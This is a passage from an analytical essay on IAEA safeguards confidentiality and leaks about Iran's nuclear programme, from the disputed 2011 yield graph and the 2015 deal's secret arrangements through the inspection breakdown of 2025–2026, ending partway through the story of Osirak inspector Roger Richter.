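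In the Associated Press' *Supposed Iranian nuke graph off; UN still worried*, a diplomat familiar with the investigation said the IAEA believed that Majid Shahriari, an Iranian nuclear scientist, had simplified the graph for officials who would not have understood the original. The IAEA also had a spreadsheet, thought to be Shahriari's, with the data needed to produce a yield of 50 kilotons. Nobody could ask Shahriari about it, because assassins had killed him two years earlier. The spreadsheet stayed secret, so outsiders could not check whether it supported this explanation or whether it came from the same government as the graph.

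Butt and Dalnoki-Veress had called the graph "either slipshod analysis or an amateurish hoax". In a later WMD Junction article, *A Graphic Distraction*, they accepted that a change of units would correct the error, but they also found that the power took about 130 nanoseconds to reach its peak, compared with 30 or 40 in a realistic fission explosion. Scott Kemp of MIT told IPS that he suspected somebody had adapted the graph from published literature, which either an Iranian researcher or a forger could have done. Butt and Dalnoki-Veress concluded that no technical analysis of the graph could establish its origin. The error was therefore a good reason to doubt that the graph came from a serious bomb design, but much weaker evidence that it was a fake.

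The graph also affected how much readers could trust the annex. The IAEA had written there that information from two governments about Iranian yield calculations in 2008 and 2009 was "of particular concern", and the diplomat confirmed that this information included the leaked graph. The dates mattered because there was less evidence of work after 2003. He also said that investigators had noticed the flaw shortly after they received the graph in 2011, but the annex does not mention it. If the investigators knew of the flaw by November, they should have disclosed it, even if they had other reasons to take the calculations seriously.

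Butt and Dalnoki-Veress wanted the IAEA to exclude any evidence whose authenticity was open to the slightest doubt. That standard would rule out nearly all intelligence about secret programmes, including tips that inspectors could confirm with a visit. A more workable rule would be to report known defects in the evidence and say how each important item was tested. The IAEA could have done this for the graph without naming the supplier.

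Hibbs was more worried about the leak's effect on the IAEA. Amano refused to confirm or deny that the agency knew the graph, and Hibbs thought he was right. But the refusal meant the IAEA could not publicly explain the error or say how much weight it had given the graph, and anonymous diplomats offered explanations instead. Hibbs concluded from his own conversations that the IAEA had probably seen the graph before the leak and had debated internally whether it was genuine. He warned that the agency's technical and political credibility would suffer seriously if it did not vet outside information rigorously and handle it carefully.

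The secrecy clauses do not stop governments from publishing their own intelligence. If this leak came from a government, as the Associated Press reported, vetting and careful storage would not have prevented it.

The leak came while member states were questioning the state-level concept, under which the IAEA plans inspections country by country. Russia was already complaining of "intelligence-driven" safeguards. A few days after the story appeared, Soltanieh told the Board that Western countries wanted to use such safeguards to get into the national security affairs of developing countries. Hibbs thought the IAEA had sound reasons for changing its methods, but warned that a coalition of unwilling states could hold back the changes if the agency did not deal with these concerns.

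## Iran, 2015 and 2016: a nuclear deal with documents legislators could not read

On 14 July 2015, Iran concluded a nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It had still not settled the IAEA's questions about its past weapons work. Iran agreed to remove two thirds of its installed centrifuges for ten years and, for fifteen years, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms. It also agreed to remove the core of its Arak reactor, which could have made plutonium for weapons. The other parties would lift sanctions once the IAEA had verified these steps, which it did on 16 January 2016. A Joint Commission of all eight parties would settle disputes.

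On the day of the deal, Amano also signed a timetable with Iran for resolving the questions about weapons work by the end of the year. The timetable, the IAEA's *Road-map for the Clarification of Past and Present Outstanding Issues* (2015), mentions two separate arrangements, one for the issues in the 2011 annex, including the alleged studies, and one for the suspected explosives chamber at the Parchin military base. The IAEA put the timetable on its website but kept both arrangements secret.

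### What Congress had asked for

The *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*, passed that May, required the President to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran within five days of reaching it. While Congress reviewed the text, he could not ease the sanctions it had imposed. The act covers any agreement that includes the United States or commits it to act, and it counts "any additional materials related thereto", such as side agreements and technical understandings, as part of the agreement.

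The United States was not a party to the two arrangements and made no commitments under them. But it was a party to the nuclear deal, which made sanctions relief depend on Iran completing the steps in the timetable, so the arrangements were clearly related to the deal. Congress probably had the better reading of its own law, but that didn't help much because an American statute cannot oblige the IAEA to hand over a document.

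The IAEA's spokesman said the agency had hundreds of similar arrangements with states, setting out how inspectors work at particular sites, and could not publish any of them. *Access to IAEA Agreements With Iran Gets Controversial* (McIntosh, 2015) reproduced the spokesman's statement and Amano's explanation that if he broke a promise of confidentiality, "No country will share information with us."

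Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 5 August. According to the hearing record, *The Implications of Sanctions Relief Under the Iran Agreement* (2016), she said the administration had given Congress every document it had but did not have these two. She said it had not insisted on getting them because it wanted the IAEA to keep protecting the agency's confidential arrangements with the United States. She conceded that an agreement meant to stop Iran from getting a bomb was a different circumstance.

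American officials gave conflicting accounts of what they had read. Secretary of State John Kerry had testified on 28 July that the administration had not seen the contents. Sherman told Bob Corker, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, that she and her experts had seen provisional versions but not the final ones. Later in the same hearing, she told Senator Pat Toomey that she believed the documents she had seen were final. She also said that the IAEA had consulted all six powers about the technical details during the negotiations. Because the IAEA had discussed the arrangements with selected foreign officials, its confidentiality rule looks less absolute than Amano's explanation suggested.

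Congress got two briefings that day. Sherman promised to use a classified session to tell the whole Senate everything she knew, and Amano met Corker's committee informally. Corker said afterwards that Amano had left him "far less assured", according to RFE/RL's *Iran Nuclear Watchdog's Visit Doesn't Reassure U.S. Senators*. Senators could question people who knew the arrangements but could not check the answers against the text.

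Corker also wanted the text because sanctions relief depended on Iran carrying out the agreed steps, whatever the IAEA then concluded about its past. If the steps were weak, Iran could complete them and face nothing worse than continued suspicion from the IAEA. Sherman replied that the United States had already judged that Iran had worked on weapons until 2003, and that the deal was mainly about the present programme.

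On 10 September the House of Representatives resolved by 245 votes to 186 that the President had not complied with the act and that the review period had therefore not begun (vote count from LegiScan, *Finding that the President has not complied with section 2*, 2015). The resolution came from one chamber only, and the deal went ahead.

Iran could have ended the argument by releasing the arrangements itself, since the secrecy clause binds only the IAEA. The six powers could have made this a condition of the deal, and they should have raised it before signing, even though Iran might have refused.

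### Who would take the samples

The most controversial part of the Parchin arrangement was public before the text leaked. According to The Jewish Press, a speaker at an open Senate hearing in July said that Iranians would take the samples at Parchin themselves, and neither Kerry nor the Energy Secretary, Ernest Moniz, disputed it.

On 20 August a reporter's transcript of a draft appeared as the Associated Press' *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran on inspections at Parchin* (2015). Two anonymous officials said the draft did not differ from the final version. It set out these steps:

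- Iran would give the IAEA photographs and videos of agreed locations, "taking into account military concerns".
- Iran would provide seven environmental samples from inside one building, and others from two points outside the base.
- Iran would use its own equipment, authenticated and built to the IAEA's specifications, with the IAEA's containers and seals. The IAEA would "ensure the technical authenticity" of the work.
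- Amano and his head of safeguards would then visit as guests of the Iranian government, and the two sides would hold a one-day technical meeting.

The draft did not say whether inspectors would be present during the sampling. Its opening line called the country the "Islamic State of Iran," an odd mistake in an official document. Outsiders could not tell whether this was a drafting or copying error, or a reason to doubt the text.

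The Jordan Times reported that John Boehner, the Republican Speaker of the House, asked why Iran should be trusted to inspect a military site it had tried to hide. His worry was reasonable, because a sample is only useful if it comes from the right spot and nobody tampers with it, and Iran had an obvious interest in the result.

Amano responded the same day in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*. He said he was "disturbed" by suggestions that he had given Iran responsibility for inspections, and that the arrangements were technically sound and did not compromise the IAEA's standards. People wanted to know who would take the swab samples, but he could not tell them.

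A month later, in *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran* (2015), Amano said that the Iranian side had taken the swipe samples under the IAEA's "responsibility and monitoring", and that the IAEA could confirm they were authentic. The IAEA had sometimes let other states' representatives do such work too. If this was safe to say in September, it was probably safe to say in August, though he may have needed Iran's consent first.

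Iran's atomic energy organisation said no IAEA officials had been present, according to News Sniffer's archived news report *IAEA completes investigation into Iran's nuclear past*. Both statements could be true if, for example, inspectors had watched by camera. Amano did not explain how the monitoring had worked, so the public had to take his word that it was adequate.

### What the samples showed

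The IAEA published the results in its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), which the Board derestricted on 15 December, less than two weeks after the report was dated. Iran had said the building at Parchin had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the samples contained no trace of explosives or their ingredients that would support this. New satellite images supported earlier signs that a large cylinder had stood at the location in 2000, although Amano had found no chamber in the building when he visited.

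The samples contained two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. The IAEA mentioned them in a footnote and judged that two particles were too few to show that nuclear material had been used there.

So samples swiped by Iranians undermined Iran's own account, which is decent evidence against the idea that Iran would simply hand over whatever suited it. It is weaker evidence that the inspection could have found everything, because Iran had had more than three years to clean up. After the IAEA first asked to visit in February 2012, satellites recorded Iran replacing walls and part of the roof, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground over a wide area. The IAEA wrote that this had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened. The delay probably did more damage to the inspection than letting Iranians take the samples.

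The IAEA concluded that Iran had coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards without coordination. Readers could follow much of the reasoning, but the IAEA gave no figures for some conclusions. For instance, it wrote that it had re-evaluated a uranium discrepancy found by inspectors at a laboratory in 2011 and that the amount lay within the measurement uncertainties, but it did not show the calculation. In a June 2025 resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Board noted the Director General's conclusion that some uranium from experiments at that laboratory was still unaccounted for.

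### Seven pages instead of twenty

The next dispute was about the IAEA's own reports. The regular report of 18 November 2015 was the last of the old series. The first report under the deal, IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), came out on 26 February and was seven pages long, while earlier reports had routinely exceeded twenty.

*Iran's Nuclear Veil*, an early 2017 critique by the Wisconsin Project, an American research group, compares what the IAEA reported before and after the change. The table combines that comparison with the February report. The list of sites is from the November report, as reproduced by SIPRI, a Swedish research institute.

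| Subject | Old series, to November 2015 | Report of 26 February 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium | Amount produced, the increase since the last report, and an annex on production and flows | The stock "has not exceeded 300 kg" |
| Centrifuges at Natanz | Numbers installed, operating and put into storage | 5,060 installed; no figure for those operating or in storage |
| Centrifuges at Fordow | Numbers installed, operating and put into storage | 1,044 kept in place; no enrichment |
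| Advanced centrifuges | Number of each model and how much uranium Iran fed into them | Research stayed within the deal's limits |
| Declared sites | A full list, down to nine locations in hospitals | No list |
| Heavy water | No stockpile figure | 130.9 tonnes on 17 February, against a limit of 130 |

Heinonen listed further gaps in the IAEA's reporting in *The IAEA's Latest Report Falls Short* (2016), a memo for FDD, a Washington think tank critical of the deal. The IAEA was publishing less about Iran than before, although it was learning more. It had not given the number of centrifuge rotors in Iran's inventory, which affects how quickly Iran could expand enrichment. It also had not said whether inspectors had used their new right to visit additional places under the Additional Protocol, which Iran had begun to apply in January.

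The restricted report was itself less detailed, so both governments and the public lost information. Some member states considered the report nontransparent, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016).

Amano said in March that the critics had misunderstood. The Security Council and the Board had replaced their old resolutions on Iran with new ones, and "as the basis is different, the consequences are different" (*IAEA Director-General Yukiya Amano Comments on IAEA's Reporting Requirements on Iran* (2016)). He said he would include the details the IAEA considered necessary.

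This explains why the reports now dealt with Iran's commitments under the deal, but not why the numbers were missing. In Resolution 2231 the Security Council asked for "regular updates" on those commitments without specifying how detailed the updates should be. The Wisconsin Project was right that Amano could have gone on publishing the figures. For years Iran had wanted less detailed reports, and Heinonen pointed out that the IAEA had always rejected Iran's arguments.

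Nephew (2016), a former American negotiator, gave the best defence in *Devil in the details*. He agreed that more detail would be in everyone's interest, but noted that nobody was accusing Iran of breaking the deal. The IAEA had also shown that it would give a figure when Iran exceeded a limit, as it did when Iran went 0.9 tonnes over its heavy water limit. Iran shipped out 20 tonnes a week later.

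That defence works only if readers know what counts towards each limit, and it turned out that they didn't.

### The Joint Commission's exemptions

The deal made the Joint Commission's work confidential unless the Commission decided otherwise. In September 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security revealed that the Commission had granted Iran several exemptions before the deal took effect, and the Wisconsin Project summarised them:

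- Some low-enriched uranium in waste did not count towards the 300 kilograms, and Iran could keep some uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent that the Commission judged unrecoverable.
- Iran could go on using 19 hot cells larger than the deal allowed. These are shielded rooms for handling radioactive material, which a state could use to separate plutonium.
- Iran could store heavy water in Oman, still under its own control, without counting it towards the 130 tonnes.

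The IAEA had not mentioned any of this. Its statement that the uranium stock had stayed below 300 kilograms was true under the Commission's counting rules, but a reader in February 2016 could not have known those rules existed. The exemptions may well have been sensible, since uranium that nobody can recover from waste is of little use for a bomb, but outside experts could not judge whether they were.

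John Kirby, the State Department's spokesman, replied that the Commission's work was confidential and declined to use the word "exemption". In December the Commission published eight documents, including four decisions from before the deal took effect. It was unclear whether these were all of its decisions.

The IAEA's reporting then improved. In its *February 2017 Board Report* (2017), it mentioned a new Commission decision about uranium left in processing equipment and gave a figure for the stockpile. The limit applies to uranium hexafluoride, a gas that is part fluorine, so the weight of uranium alone is lower:

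300 × 238 ÷ 352 ≈ 202.8 kilograms of uranium

Iran had 101.7 kilograms, about half the limit. Publishing the number made Iran look better than the bare statement had.

Details of nuclear-related sales to Iran also stayed secret. By December 2016 governments had submitted five proposed sales for approval. The UN reported that three had gone through, but did not describe the goods or name the buyers.

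### The enrichment plan

Iran had also given the IAEA a long-term plan for its enrichment programme as part of its declaration under the Additional Protocol, which made the plan confidential safeguards information. The IAEA reported in February 2016 that Iran was acting in line with the plan, but readers of the report could not see the plan.

In July 2016 the Associated Press published details from a leaked copy. Iran planned to start replacing its old centrifuges in January 2027 with 2,500 to 3,500 more advanced ones, which would more than double its enrichment capacity. The published deal already showed that the main limit on centrifuges would last only ten years. The leak added dates and quantities, which would not help another country build a centrifuge but mattered to anyone judging how long the deal would keep Iran a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

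### Whether publication did harm

Iran kept sharing information after the leaks, although Amano had predicted that states would stop. After the Parchin draft leaked, Iran still let the samples go to Vienna, admitted Amano to the building and met the timetable. It began applying the Additional Protocol five months after that leak. It stopped in February 2021 in a dispute over sanctions, long after the enrichment plan had leaked.

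But this is only a partial test, because Amano was warning about the IAEA breaking its own promise. If he had given Congress the Parchin arrangement himself, Iran would have had a much stronger complaint, and governments with similar arrangements might have worried about whether theirs would stay confidential. He had given Iran's parliament the same assurance of confidentiality in September 2015, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Not to Disclose Confidential Information, Amano Says in Iran*.

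The Joint Commission's documents are better evidence, since the Commission released them officially. Nothing suggests that their release helped anyone make a weapon or drove Iran out of the deal. It did give the deal's opponents something to criticise. The United States withdrew in 2018, but Donald Trump had campaigned against the deal before the Commission published anything.

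## Iran, 2020 to 2026: accusations that inspection secrets reached its enemies

In a letter of 2 December 2020, Iran told the IAEA that it intended to install three cascades, or linked groups, of advanced centrifuges in the underground plant at Natanz. The IAEA quoted the letter in a confidential report to member states, and Reuters had reported the plan by 4 December. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, complained that the report had reached the media before members of the Board could even find it. He wanted the IAEA to revise its methods, including the GovAtom website, according to Press TV's *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info* (2020), an account from Iranian state media. Russia's ambassador thought this was a good idea but doubted it would help.

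The next day Gharibabadi promised legal action. He objected to the amount of detail in the IAEA's reports and to how it sent them out, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*. Two months later Iran sent its long letter of complaint about restricted reports.

Iran had a good point about procedure, since it had written in confidence and journalists knew the contents within two days. The harm from the leak is harder to see. The nuclear deal allowed only Iran's oldest centrifuge model in the underground plant, so Iran was giving notice that it would cross a published limit. The plant's location was already public, and knowing the number and model of the machines would not help anyone build a centrifuge.

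Journalists continued to get the reports early. Reuters saw the report of 31 May 2025 on the day the IAEA issued it. The Associated Press also saw the report of 4 June 2026 on its day of issue, six days before the Board made it public. By then, each side was also accusing the other of something much more serious than leaking to the press.

### IAEA papers in Iranian hands

*Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022), a Wall Street Journal article, reported that Iranian officials had obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006. The officials wrote comments on them and discussed how to respond to the inspectors, including by falsifying company records and clearing out sites before a visit. They said they had obtained the reports through "intelligence methods". The reports were probably internal, since Iran, as a member state, already received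 those written for governments.

Iran International's *Iran Obtained Secret IAEA Documents That Helped Hide Nuclear Information* (2022) explains that once Iran could work out what the IAEA knew, it could volunteer that much and hide the rest. This is the adaptation cost that Carnegie and Carson describe. In their theory, secure storage keeps it low.

The Journal had seen the papers because Israel had taken them from an Iranian archive in 2018. Less than a week after the article, Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, posted a link to eight files that he said proved Iran's theft, SpaceWar reported. Even if every page was genuine, Israel chose which files to release, and it opposed the talks then under way to revive the nuclear deal.

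Three years later the IAEA made a similar accusation itself. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), dated 31 May, reported "conclusive evidence" that Iran had actively collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents. The Secretariat wrote the report because the Board had asked in November 2024 for a full assessment of Iran's possible undeclared nuclear material. According to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025), the documents included questions that inspectors planned to ask on future visits. The IAEA did not explain in its report how Iran had got the documents.

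Iran answered on 3 June with a long note, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran called the accusation slander, complained that the IAEA had offered no proof, and demanded that it withdraw the claim.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, repeated the accusation at a press conference on 9 June. According to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, he said the IAEA had clearly established that Iranian authorities had its documents. He called this "bad" and said the matter dated back a few years. A reporter asked whether these were Iranian papers that Israel had seized and given to the IAEA. Grossi said no, and mentioned documents from member states and the IAEA's own assessments. He did not say whether the documents included the files that Israel had released in 2022.

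The accusation is probably true. The IAEA can recognise its own documents, and it had little to gain from admitting it had lost control of them. But it published nothing an outsider could check. It could have said how many documents Iran had, which years they came from and whether it had found the leak, without revealing their contents. Governments that had given the IAEA intelligence had at least as much reason as the public to want those answers.

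Iran's note also contained figures that the IAEA normally keeps from the public. To show how well it cooperated, Iran quoted figures from the restricted safeguards report for 2024. Inspectors had carried out 493 inspections in Iran, which took 1,260 days of work, and the IAEA had spent about €22.6 million there from its regular budget. Iran was free to publish these facts about itself.

### The letters and the scientists' names

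In early June 2025 Iranian media announced that Iran's intelligence services had obtained a large archive of secret Israeli documents. On 10 June the Iranian news agency Fars quoted an unnamed intelligence source who claimed the archive showed that the IAEA had secretly passed Iran's confidential letters to Israel. Fars also reported that the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. The Russian state news agency TASS relayed both claims in *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*.

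Either act would be a serious breach of the IAEA's secrecy clauses. After what had happened at UNSCOM, Iran's claims deserved a proper look.

Iranian outlets published the first documents on 12 June. According to Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025), the Tasnim news agency, affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, wrote that the documents showed Grossi fully carrying out Israel's orders. Tasnim's evidence included images of emails. Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025) described alleged records of meetings between Grossi and Merav Zafary-Odiz, a former Israeli envoy to the IAEA, and a request for an immediate meeting on 10 May 2016. Grossi was then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and did not work for the IAEA.

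The Jerusalem Post found only public records of Grossi's visits to Israel, correspondence about routine consultations, and some of Zafary-Odiz's personal emails. The newspaper is Israeli and not neutral, but the other accounts describe nothing more damaging. None of them mentions a list of scientists or an Iranian letter to the IAEA among the published pages. The documents show that an Israeli diplomat lobbied for Israel's position, as Iranian diplomats do for Iran's.

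The claim about the names is especially hard to test because Israel had other ways to learn them. It had Iran's own archive, and the Security Council had put Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's weapons programme, on a public sanctions list in 2007, thirteen years before his assassination.

Grossi's answers mostly addressed other points. On 9 June, before Fars published its claims, he said that the IAEA had received no official communication about the archive and that it seemed to concern Soreq, an Israeli research centre that the IAEA inspects (The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*). He had also insisted that the IAEA independently checked documents it received from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. This answered complaints about the IAEA receiving Israeli intelligence, which the rules allow, but did not address whether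 Iranian letters were passed on. The Jerusalem Post reported that he did not respond directly when the hardline newspaper Kayhan accused him of ties to Mossad and wrote that he should be sentenced to death if he entered Iran.

A flat denial would have settled little anyway. The IAEA logs all activity on its safeguards network, so once Iran had said which letters it meant, an outside auditor could check who had opened them and publish the result without publishing the letters.

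Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, gave the story less attention than the Iranian media did. He wrote four letters to Grossi between 13 and 22 June, while Israel was bombing Iran. The IAEA later circulated them under the title *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Eslami accused Grossi of inaction and complicity, and of saying publicly that it would take "very, very destructive force" to affect Iran's facilities. He did not mention scientists' names or letters being passed on, although Fars had made its claims only days earlier.

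### Reports that Iran's enemies may lawfully read

Much of Iran's complaint was about the IAEA's ordinary reporting to governments. On 19 June 2025 Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, called the IAEA an "accomplice" in the war. Press TV's *Iran raps IAEA chief for betraying non-proliferation regime, facilitating Israeli aggression* (2025) tied the accusation to the assessment of 31 May, which it described as politically motivated.

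According to The Star's *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025), the IAEA concluded in that assessment that three sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. The agency had no credible indications that such a programme was ongoing. Inspectors had earlier found particles of processed uranium at two of the three sites, and at a warehouse where the IAEA thought Iran had stored equipment from the programme. Iran replied that the main conclusions rested on Israeli fabrications, that saboteurs had probably contaminated the sites, and that it was seeing several of the allegations for the first time. The last point is fair, and resembles Iran's 2008 complaint that it could not have copies of the evidence against it.

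On 12 June, the day before Israel attacked Iran, the Board found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.

The United States sits on the Board and Israel is a member of the IAEA, so both governments could read the assessment legally. A leak to the press could not give them any new information, though it could help them make their case to the public. Reuters noted in a story carried by the Cyprus Mail (2026) that Washington could use the report of 27 February 2026 to argue that Iran was hiding its nuclear activities. The IAEA had singled out Isfahan because of a new enrichment plant there and the highly enriched uranium that Iran had stored in tunnels. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the report.

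The timing doesn't show that the report influenced the attack. President Trump had already massed forces in the region, and the IAEA's evidence of traffic at the tunnel entrance came from satellite images that anyone could buy. But Iran has a real problem that better protection against leaks would not solve. If some IAEA members may bomb the country under inspection, an honest report to members can help them choose targets. In November 2025, the Board had instructed Grossi to include the locations of Iran's uranium in his reports. Iran's 2021 proposal to send reports only to Board members would have kept them from Israel, at least officially, but not from the United States.

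### How the inspectors lost access

The table gives the main steps, and most of its dates come from the IAEA's report of 4 June 2026. Iran International dates the inspectors' departure to 4 July 2025, and Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the cancelled visit to Isfahan.

| Date | Event | Effect on inspections |
|---|---|---|
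| 12 June 2025 | The Board finds Iran in breach; Iran declares a new enrichment plant at Isfahan | Inspectors plan to visit the plant the next day |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iran; the United States bombs three nuclear facilities on 22 June | The IAEA stops verification and decides to withdraw its inspectors for safety |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation | The inspectors leave by 4 July |
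| 9 September 2025 | Grossi and Iran's foreign minister sign an agreement in Cairo | The two sides agree procedures for returning to all declared facilities |
| 20 November 2025 | The Board demands information on Iran's uranium and centrifuges | Iran ends the Cairo agreement the same day |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again | The IAEA stops verification a second time |
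| 1–3 June 2026 | Inspectors visit the Bushehr power station | They have no access to Iran's other facilities |

In a speech published by the IAEA (2025), Grossi described the Cairo agreement to the Board only in general terms. He said the text was not public because it dealt with how to carry out safeguards. Ten years earlier, Amano had given much the same reason for keeping the Parchin arrangement secret.

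By June 2026 the IAEA could report almost nothing about the present. Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities. Seven that held nuclear material had been hit in June 2025, and Iran had given the IAEA no account of what had happened to them or to the material. The IAEA estimated that on the day of the first attack Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. In the measure that the IAEA uses for bomb material, that comes to

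440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

Inspectors should normally check such material every month. They had not seen it for nearly a year, and the IAEA wrote that it did not know how much Iran still had or where it was.

The Board published this report, so citizens could read the same figures as their governments. More openness by the IAEA would not have helped them learn where the uranium was, because the IAEA did not know. Trump said that month that he knew exactly where it was, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, and if he was right, the United States had not learned this from the inspectors.

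### How much the leaks explain

Iran had complained about leaks since at least 2005 but kept admitting inspectors for twenty years, and it received nearly 500 inspections in 2024. Leaks alone therefore seem a poor explanation for why it stopped admitting them.

Iran had already cut back inspectors' access before the attacks, but it gave other reasons. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, stopped giving early notice of new plants and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. It said it did so because the United States had withdrawn from the nuclear deal and the European parties had not kept their side of it. It later barred some experienced European inspectors in response to what it called a political action by their governments on the Board.

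The attacks explain the break in June 2025 much better than the accusations do. Verification stopped the day the bombing began, and the IAEA had already decided to withdraw its inspectors when Iran's suspension law took effect. Grossi called the suspension "inevitable".

According to Newsday, by February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power station still under construction, but into none of the bombed ones. If Iran's main grievance had been that the IAEA could not keep secrets, it would have had the same reason to close both kinds of site, whereas the bombing gave it a specific reason to close the damaged ones.

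Another possible reason for this pattern is that Iran wanted to keep its enemies guessing about how much uranium had survived. It would then have kept inspectors away even if it trusted them completely. The IAEA tried to meet some of Iran's security concerns by offering in February 2026 to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at another location, such as the atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran. The second war began ten days later. The IAEA has maintained throughout that Iran had no right to suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

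The Board's decisions mattered too. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on the day of the November resolution, five months after the fighting had ended and with no new attack since.

Iran's official explanations focused mainly on the attacks. It told the IAEA on 2 February 2026 that "acts of aggression" and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable and impracticable. Dawn reported that Gharibabadi, by then a deputy foreign minister, wrote in June that the loss of access had followed attacks on safeguarded sites.

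The attacks probably made confidentiality more important to Iran. In 2020, a leaked figure about centrifuges at Natanz was an embarrassment. After two governments had bombed its nuclear sites and threatened to do it again, Iran might want to keep the location of a uranium store from everyone, including inspectors whose reports those governments could read. The leaks made it harder to trust the IAEA with that information, but without the attacks they would probably have continued to prompt only angry letters, as they had for two decades.

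### November 2026

At the start of November Eslami told the Russian state broadcaster RT that Grossi had in effect become one of Iran's enemies, "relaying information on to them". The IAEA did not immediately respond, according to *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026), by Cuba's state news agency, Prensa Latina. In the remarks that Prensa Latina quoted, Eslami did not specify what information he meant or offer evidence. He could have been alleging a secret transfer of the kind Fars had described, which would be a serious breach of the rules, or objecting to the reports that Grossi must send to the Board. The accusation means little until Eslami says which he meant.

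On 13 November the IAEA sent its next report to member states, and the Associated Press and Reuters both saw it that day. Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. The only plant they had visited since the second war began was Bushehr, which they had inspected again in September. The IAEA was increasingly concerned about the Isfahan enrichment plant, which it had never entered. It did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

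*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press story carried by Naharnet, also described a letter from Iran that the public learned of through a leaked confidential report. Iran wrote that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while Trump was threatening further attacks. It was also worried about a recent American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and stressed that nobody should disclose, misuse or exploit what the IAEA knew. The worry was reasonable, since such a reward could tempt anyone with access to safeguards files.

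Two days later Baghaei blamed American and European pressure for the repeated early leaks, which he called a "structural and intentional flaw" in how the IAEA was run. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, published his remarks in *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). "Structural" is fair, given how many governments receive each report. But any of those governments could have leaked the reports, so it is hard to show that anyone in the Secretariat intended the leaks.

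Iran did not soften its position for the rest of the month. On 19 November its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for disrupted monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). After Grossi again called for cooperation with inspectors, Revolutionary Guards adviser Mohammad Reza Naghdi warned that Grossi would get what he deserved (eju.tv's *El régimen de Irán volvió a amenazar a Rafael Grossi* (2026)). By 30 November Eslami had rejected the IAEA's inspection demands and called for condemnation of the American and Israeli strikes (Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026)).

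## Inspectors who disagreed in public

Most of the leaks about Iran probably came from governments. But inspectors have occasionally gone public because they thought their organisation's files contradicted its public statements, even though the secrecy rules apply to them whether or not they are right.

### Roger Richter and the Osirak reactor

On 7 June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor at Tuwaitha in Iraq that had not yet started up. Israel said Iraq meant to use it to make a bomb. Within days Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's Director General, told the Board that inspectors could have detected a diversion. Roger Richter, a nuclear engineer and the only American inspector in the IAEA's Middle East section, disagreed. He resigned on 16 June and testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee three days later. According to JTA's *Nuclear expert says international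 inspection agency could not have detected an Iraqi*, he said Iraq could have "thwarted" the inspections.

Richter worried that Iraq could use the reactor to make plutonium. The fuel did not worry him, since inspectors could count it and Iraq's supply held only about 12.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, at most half a significant quantity. But a running reactor produces neutrons, which turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. Iraq could have placed uranium around the core, left it there for some months and removed it before the inspectors came, and the fuel accounts would still have balanced. Senator Alan Cranston showed the committee IAEA documents which, he said, indicated that Iraq could have made enough plutonium for up to three bombs, probably without inspectors noticing (from JTA's *Cranston presents IAEA documents showing Iraq could have produced up to three*).

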